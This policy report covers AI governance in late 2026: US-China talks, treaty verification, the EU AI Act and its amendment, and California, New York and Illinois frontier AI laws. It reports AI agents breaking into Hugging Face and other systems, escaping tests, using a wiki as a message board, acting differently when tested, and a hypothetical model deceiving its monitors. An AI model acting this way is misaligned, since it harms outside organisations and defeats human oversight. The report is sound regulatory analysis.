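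The majority could still negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did in 1997 after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The ban still did a lot of good because landmines were in use in dozens of countries. A treaty on frontier models would do far less good without the United States and China, because their companies build nearly all of those models.

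### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI on and off since May 2024, when officials met in Geneva. That meeting was a mismatch, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed, in a statement of intent rather than a treaty, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

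Contact resumed in May 2026, when President Trump visited China. Beijing announced afterwards that the two leaders would launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, but the White House did not formally confirm this at first (Geopolitechs, in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with a round due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

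Accounts differ on how firm the channel is. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed only to discuss an incident-notification mechanism. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke of "no specific new AI developments". But late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the White House as saying that the leaders agreed to create the channel. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also says they agreed to "establish" it.

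The two governments probably did promise a channel, since their announcements are better evidence than Greer's remark. But it is still only a promise, and none of these accounts specifies what counts as an incident, how quickly a government must report one, or what happens if it doesn't.

An American official compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. If AI agents built in one country broke into computers in the other, the victim might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Such a break-in is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But the channel would not make any AI model safer, just as the hotline did not remove any missiles.

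Neither Xi nor Trump moved towards binding rules. Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". Trump said of regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is", and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. They did agree on some terminology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

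### Europe's pact and Canada's board

Other governments have tried to go further. On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries called for tighter control of AI at the UN General Assembly, while the US government opposed new regulation (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In November, Canada and other states signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The Paris Call is another declaration, so it has the same weakness as those from the summits.

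The EU wants a global pact and sees an opportunity in the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This optimism seems premature because, although Congress can pass domestic laws, the president negotiates treaties, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

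Canada's proposal is more concrete. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a Technology Stability Board, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he was working with G7 counterparts on an international safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Several European civil society groups have asked EU leaders to back the board. It was still a proposal on 3 December, when Solomon told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

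The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it in 2009 to watch for dangers in the world's financial system. Its standards have legal force only when member countries write them into national law, and members review one another's progress. A technology board on the same lines would not be a binding agreement, but it could produce rules that become binding country by country, without a treaty that the US Senate has to approve. It would also be responsible for tracking promises, a job the summits never gave to anyone.

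### Does agreement need a crisis first?

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board during a financial crisis, and many people expect international oversight of AI to come about the same way. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, "when the costs of inaction become too great to ignore".

Some past international agreements came soon after a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty requiring them to notify one another of such accidents, and it was in force by the end of October. Even people planning for an AI slowdown tend to assume that something must go wrong first. For example, the scenario in *How could the US and China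 verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) begins after a warning shot.

The main objection is that governments already have enough reason to act. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether that is right depends on how dangerous an AI race is.

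Suppose each country values winning the race at 100 and a slower, shared pace at 60, and that racing carries a probability *p* of a disaster valued at −1,000 by each of them. If its rival holds back, a country can expect 100 − 1,000*p* from racing and 60 from holding back, so racing is better only if *p* is below 4 per cent. If the rival races, though, holding back gives up the chance of winning and may add very little safety, so racing can still be the better choice. It is therefore stable for both countries to race or for both to hold back, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

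These numbers are invented, but they help show where the disagreement lies. A crisis would persuade leaders that *p* is high. Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds only if leaders believe this before a crisis, and Trump's remarks in September suggest that he does not.

A crisis might also fail to produce a binding agreement. The Hugging Face break-in was a serious warning, but the Trump-Xi summit two months later produced only a communication channel and no rules. A larger disaster might be irreversible, or it might frighten governments into speeding up their own programmes. Governments have also sometimes acted before a crisis. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. That ban was easier to agree on than one on frontier AI would be, because few armies thought they needed such lasers.

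Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, likewise want urgent legal work in response to the technology companies' own warnings. The two camps are closer than they sound, because if a crisis does create a brief chance to agree a treaty, governments will need to have a text and a way to check compliance ready, and both take years to prepare.

### How states could check a treaty

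Verification means checking that every party follows the agreed rules. In the example above, it lets a country hold back without relying on its rival's word. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

Inspectors have to be able to measure whether developers are following a treaty's rules. A treaty could require safety tests before a developer widely releases any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Inspectors would then need to know which models, data and code the developer had used, so that they could test the right system. Even full compliance might not achieve the treaty's purpose, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, and some models behave differently when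 they can detect that they are being tested.

Inspectors would also need to know where advanced chips are and what they have been used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. The methods overlap so that a cheat would have to defeat all six. Many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker.

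Spot checks could be an effective way to detect forbidden training runs if inspectors had a full list of chips. Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. If inspectors examined a random 1 per cent of chips, a forbidden run on 1,000 chips would escape detection with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A run on 20 chips would escape 82 per cent of the time. Large runs are thus much easier to detect than small ones, and chips missing from the list would never be checked.

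Secrecy is another obstacle. Companies don't want foreign inspectors to see their models, and governments don't want to install monitoring equipment built by a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, discusses equipment that both sides inspect, sealed enclosures around AI hardware, and confidential computing, in which a protected system runs a check and reveals only the result. It also finds that strictly governing even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful, so a first treaty would not have to cover everything.

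Nuclear arms control suggests what a first AI treaty might look like. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, starts from early 1963, when Washington and Moscow disagreed over how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from afar, and carried on testing underground. The AI equivalent would probably cover the largest data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much power, and leave smaller projects alone.

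Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, also draws on the nuclear record. Panda advises against planning for every worst case, and recommends taking definitions seriously and doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Two proposed steps would require neither a treaty nor a crisis. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

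## How much of the EU's AI Act is in force, and has it been weakened?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, binds any company that offers a frontier model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. In early December 2026 its bans and its rules for general-purpose models applied, but the EU had postponed most of its rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 or later. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had gained the power to fine model developers four months earlier, but so far it had only asked them questions.

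### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

The Commission's draft of April 2021, which came a year and a half before ChatGPT, sorted AI by use. It proposed bans for uses with unacceptable risks, strict duties for high-risk uses and light duties for limited-risk ones. That works for software with one job, such as ranking job applicants, but less well for a model that can also write computer code and answer medical questions, because the developer can't know what every customer will do with it. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

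The EU published the final text on 12 July 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Its requirements had different start dates, between six months and three years later.

### Duties that depend on the use

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for photos to build facial recognition databases. The ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

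High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

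The transparency duties are lighter. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, and companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Most other AI, such as spam filters, faces no new duties.

### Duties on general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act adds heavier duties for systemic-risk models, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission when a model's training uses more than 10^25 operations, but can argue that the model shouldn't be classed as a systemic-risk model.

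Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company that refuses access to its model or gives false, incomplete or misleading answers.

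The threshold may become outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance for these models assumed the duties would fall on about 5 to 15 companies. In a July 2025 statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add measures of capability to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

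Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the legal text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The three examples of systemic-risk models in the experts' statement, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all qualify for this extra time. The extra time has limited effect because developers replace their best models within months, and each replacement has to comply from the start.

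### The Code of Practice

The Act describes model developers' duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to systemic-risk models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

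A company that follows the safety chapter starts by writing a safety framework. The framework divides each major risk into tiers and describes the safeguards the company would need at each tier, so it works as a set of if-then commitments. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. While developing a model, it runs quick tests at trigger points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

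The company carries out a full assessment before releasing a model. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Incident reports have separate deadlines, such as five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

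The Code is much more specific than anything governments agreed at the AI summits. Its main weakness is that each company defines acceptable risk for itself. The company has to justify its definition, but two companies could get the same test result, make different decisions, and both comply with the Code.

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply by following the Code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance another way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that when the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, observers expected signatories to get lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government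 accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Even so, following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards, technical specifications that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can do that. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

Most leading Western developers signed all three chapters. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, and the Commission's later list has 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and considered the other rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). Meta did not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed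 either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code therefore covers American laboratories well but almost no Chinese ones, although the Act applies to both when they sell in Europe.

### What applies now

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates. The table shows the Act's status in early December 2026.

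| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment | Does it apply now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Same | Yes |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | Not in the 2024 law | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same | Yes for newer models; by 2 August 2027 for those on the market before August 2025 |
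| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Same | Yes |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Same for new systems; 2 December 2026 for existing ones | Yes |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No, 16 months late |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No, 12 months late |

### Did the 2026 amendment weaken the Act?

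The European Parliament adopted the change on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and national governments followed on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules on high-risk uses were due to start.

The official reason was that companies and governments weren't ready. A company that follows harmonised standards can presume that its high-risk system is legal, but those standards hardly existed. In May 2023 the Commission had asked the standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Some countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

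This is a good reason for a delay. Without it, companies would have faced duties with no agreed way to meet them, and in some countries there would have been no regulator to check. But it does not explain the other changes, several of which made the law looser:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support such understanding.
- Machinery moves out of the Act's main high-risk system. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.
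- The definition of a safety component is narrower, and leaves out AI that only adds convenience or improves performance.
- The Commission can limit some high-risk duties where another EU law gives equal protection.

The 16-month delay also increases the number of products that will be exempt after the rules start. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool in October 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, which it would have had to meet before launch under the original dates. Frequent redesigns will end many of these exemptions.

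Other changes made the law stricter. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, argues that the amendment delayed one part of the Act and expanded another. Besides adding the new ban, the amendment gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The guide says nothing already in force was rolled back. This is nearly right, but the duty on staff knowledge, which had applied since February 2025, is an exception.

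Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the amendment from the opposite side. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and had hoped for a real reduction. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gain the EU time.

Each side is right about a different part of the law. Most of the high-risk duties remain in the law, so a company that found them too heavy in 2024 has gained little except more time. But the delay matters to someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects in early 2027, because duties that would have protected that person won't apply yet. The new dates may not be final. The EU has told the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but if they are late again, the argument for another postponement will be as strong as it was in 2026.

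The amendment changed very little for frontier models. The duties and the start of enforcement did not change. The only notable change is that the Commission lost its power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, which could have given the Code general validity across the EU. The EU reasoned that codes have limited legal effect anyway.

### The first questions to companies

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. In late August 2026 it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly those not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

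OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the Office documents about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office found the documents insufficient. Both companies had signed the Code, but dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had demanded more information from them.

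According to a report summarised by Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question concerns whether developers will still be able to detect such behaviour in future models.

It is also unclear whether companies report incidents promptly. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it, so the filing date could show whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

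The larger legal problem is whether the Act covers the break-ins. The Act exempts research, and the agents were being tested when they escaped. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law applies to models that escape from a test, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute that it does. People quoted in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) said the Commission could answer that the failure was in how the companies assessed risk during internal research.

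The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, gives the Commission's side some support because it calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including development before release. A voluntary code cannot extend the law, but it makes it awkward for signatories to argue that nobody expected them to manage risks during testing. If the companies win anyway, the Act will have a serious gap, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it.

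### What the Commission can do next

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies.

Besides asking questions, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint others to do so, and demand the access they need. It can then order a company to reduce a risk, usually after a structured dialogue in which the company may offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. On 11 September, Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and publicly raised the possibility of recalls.

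A recall would be an odd remedy for these incidents, since the agents escaped from tests, not from a product on sale in Europe. The company could keep running the same tests in the United States. If the Act applies, a fine or a binding commitment on how the company tests would address the problem more directly.

The civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they also complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those claims itself, including how much computation a company used and how its models performed in tests.

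The complaint is largely justified. A company decides which tests to run, judges the results against its own criteria and writes the report that the AI Office reads. The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps only if the Office can tell when an answer is misleading. The EU can do some testing of its own, however. By 10 September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

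The AI Office would need more staff to do more checking. The experts behind the safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. The 2026 amendment calls for enough permanent experts but sets no number. Even a well-staffed office would find it harder to reconstruct what happened inside a company's laboratory than to test a finished model, because the company holds nearly all the records.

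## Has the United States moved toward binding rules for AI developers?

Congress has never passed a law on how companies build or release frontier AI models, so the binding rules in the United States come from three states. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The Trump administration wants Congress to override such laws, but Congress had not done so by early December 2026.

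### Biden's reporting duties

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. Leading companies had already made voluntary safety pledges to the White House that summer, but the order could compel them to act. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

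Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training, how the model had done in safety tests, and how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

The order let officials read the test results but gave them no power to stop a release, and a company that ran few tests had few results to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, directs agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI.

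One signature ended the federal reporting duties after less than 15 months. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to offer reviews of new frontier models, but these are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Officials may learn more from a review than from a company's own report, but the company can now decline, which it could not do in 2024. The 10^26 threshold outlived Biden's order because state legislators copied it.

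### The attempts to block state laws

Without a federal law, states were free to write their own, and Republican leaders in Washington tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The vote was a clear defeat for the moratorium, but the 99 senators who voted to remove it did not all support state regulation. Some who had backed the moratorium, including Ted Cruz, voted for removal after a compromise on a shorter version collapsed.

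By November 2025 Republicans were circulating preemption language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing it (California Attorney General, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). The provision did not make it into the defence bill either.

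On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on indirect pressure. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states and directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed two federal agencies to consider national rules that would displace state ones, and White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would do the same.

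The order didn't stop states from passing AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI law about a week later, and Illinois followed in July. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found in June that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them not to do. In March the White House was urging Congress to preempt state laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which it would probably not have needed to do if the order had worked. It is harder to know how many bills state legislators softened or dropped for fear of a lawsuit or a loss of funds.

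The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since the order. It contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about presidents acting alone. Its claim is less certain for agencies, because an agency can override state law when Congress has given it authority over the subject. No federal statute plainly gives an agency that authority over frontier models, so a court would probably have to decide.

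### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was much tougher than the law it has now. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to have a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the attorney general to sue them if their models did serious damage.

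Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, reports his concern that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. In his veto message, Newsom argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), other critics thought the computation threshold would become outdated, catching routine models while missing smaller ones with worrying abilities.

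The objection about size cannot have been decisive, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. But SB 53 requires much less of the companies above that threshold.

In between, a group of experts convened by Newsom had published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They took no position on any particular bill but emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this may have given Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, the go-ahead to try again.

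SB 53 kept the written safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. It also extended the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days. Carnegie sees the same shift toward transparency and away from liability in other state bills after the veto.

SB 53 is still a binding rule. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

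The framework must also cover models that a company uses internally, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight. California law can therefore impose duties on companies before they put a model on the market. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act does the same.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

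The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, as Cooley notes, and the maximum penalties fell by 90%. An earlier amendment had already removed outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But New York improved on California's law in one important way, by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the act. The office, funded by fees on large developers, can add reporting or publication requirements without going back to the legislature, so it can close a gap in months.

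Illinois brought back the audits when its governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. The auditor must know about frontier model safety, examine the company's internal controls and explain every failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

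Auditors check whether a company obeys the law and follows its own framework, but the company writes that framework and chooses the auditor. The first audits are not due until 2028, when today's frontier models will probably be obsolete. Even so, an auditor with access to internal records may catch failures that regulators and the public would otherwise miss.

### What a large developer must do

Suppose a company earned $2 billion in 2027 and trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the states' threshold. It then used another 3 × 10^25 operations to improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. California counts both stages, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. The company is a large frontier developer because its revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. It releases the model on 1 March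 2028, when all three laws will be fully in force.

The company must already have its framework on its website. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework every year. It can weaken the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

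By the day it releases a model, the company must publish a transparency report that describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, and discloses how far outsiders took part in them. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

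SB 53 also requires covered developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries because the law exempts them from the state's public records law.

At noon on 10 March, the company's engineers discover that the model has been deceiving their monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has been hurt, but California counts this as a critical safety incident and gives the company until 25 March to report it. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, until noon on 13 March. If the company finds that people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

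| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
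| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If the company misses every deadline for this incident, it could be fined $1 million in each of the three states. The $3 million total is 0.15 per cent of its yearly revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $60 million. Repeated violations would raise the American total, but a large developer could treat fines of this size as a minor business cost. A public finding that it broke its own safety rules would probably do it more harm.

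The three laws have effects well beyond the states that passed them. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would make the state laws a de facto national standard. This seems right for anything a company publishes, since readers in Texas can see the same framework as readers in California. A company that has prepared a report for New York in three days also has little reason to wait until day 15 to send the same report to California.

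Other states may join them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that are also based on publishing and following a safety framework, and reports signs of an emerging consensus.

It is too early to know how well the laws work. Only California's, SB 53, applied in 2026, and the first public summary of incident reports under it is due in January 2027. The summary will be anonymous and combine all companies, so it may show how many incidents occurred but not who was responsible. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the office's most prominent case against a frontier developer relies mainly on much older laws.

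### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and the public benefit corporation whose creation his office had agreed a year earlier not to oppose.

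California Attorney General Bonta makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments. He alleges that the company removed safeguards from experimental models, failed to follow its own policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

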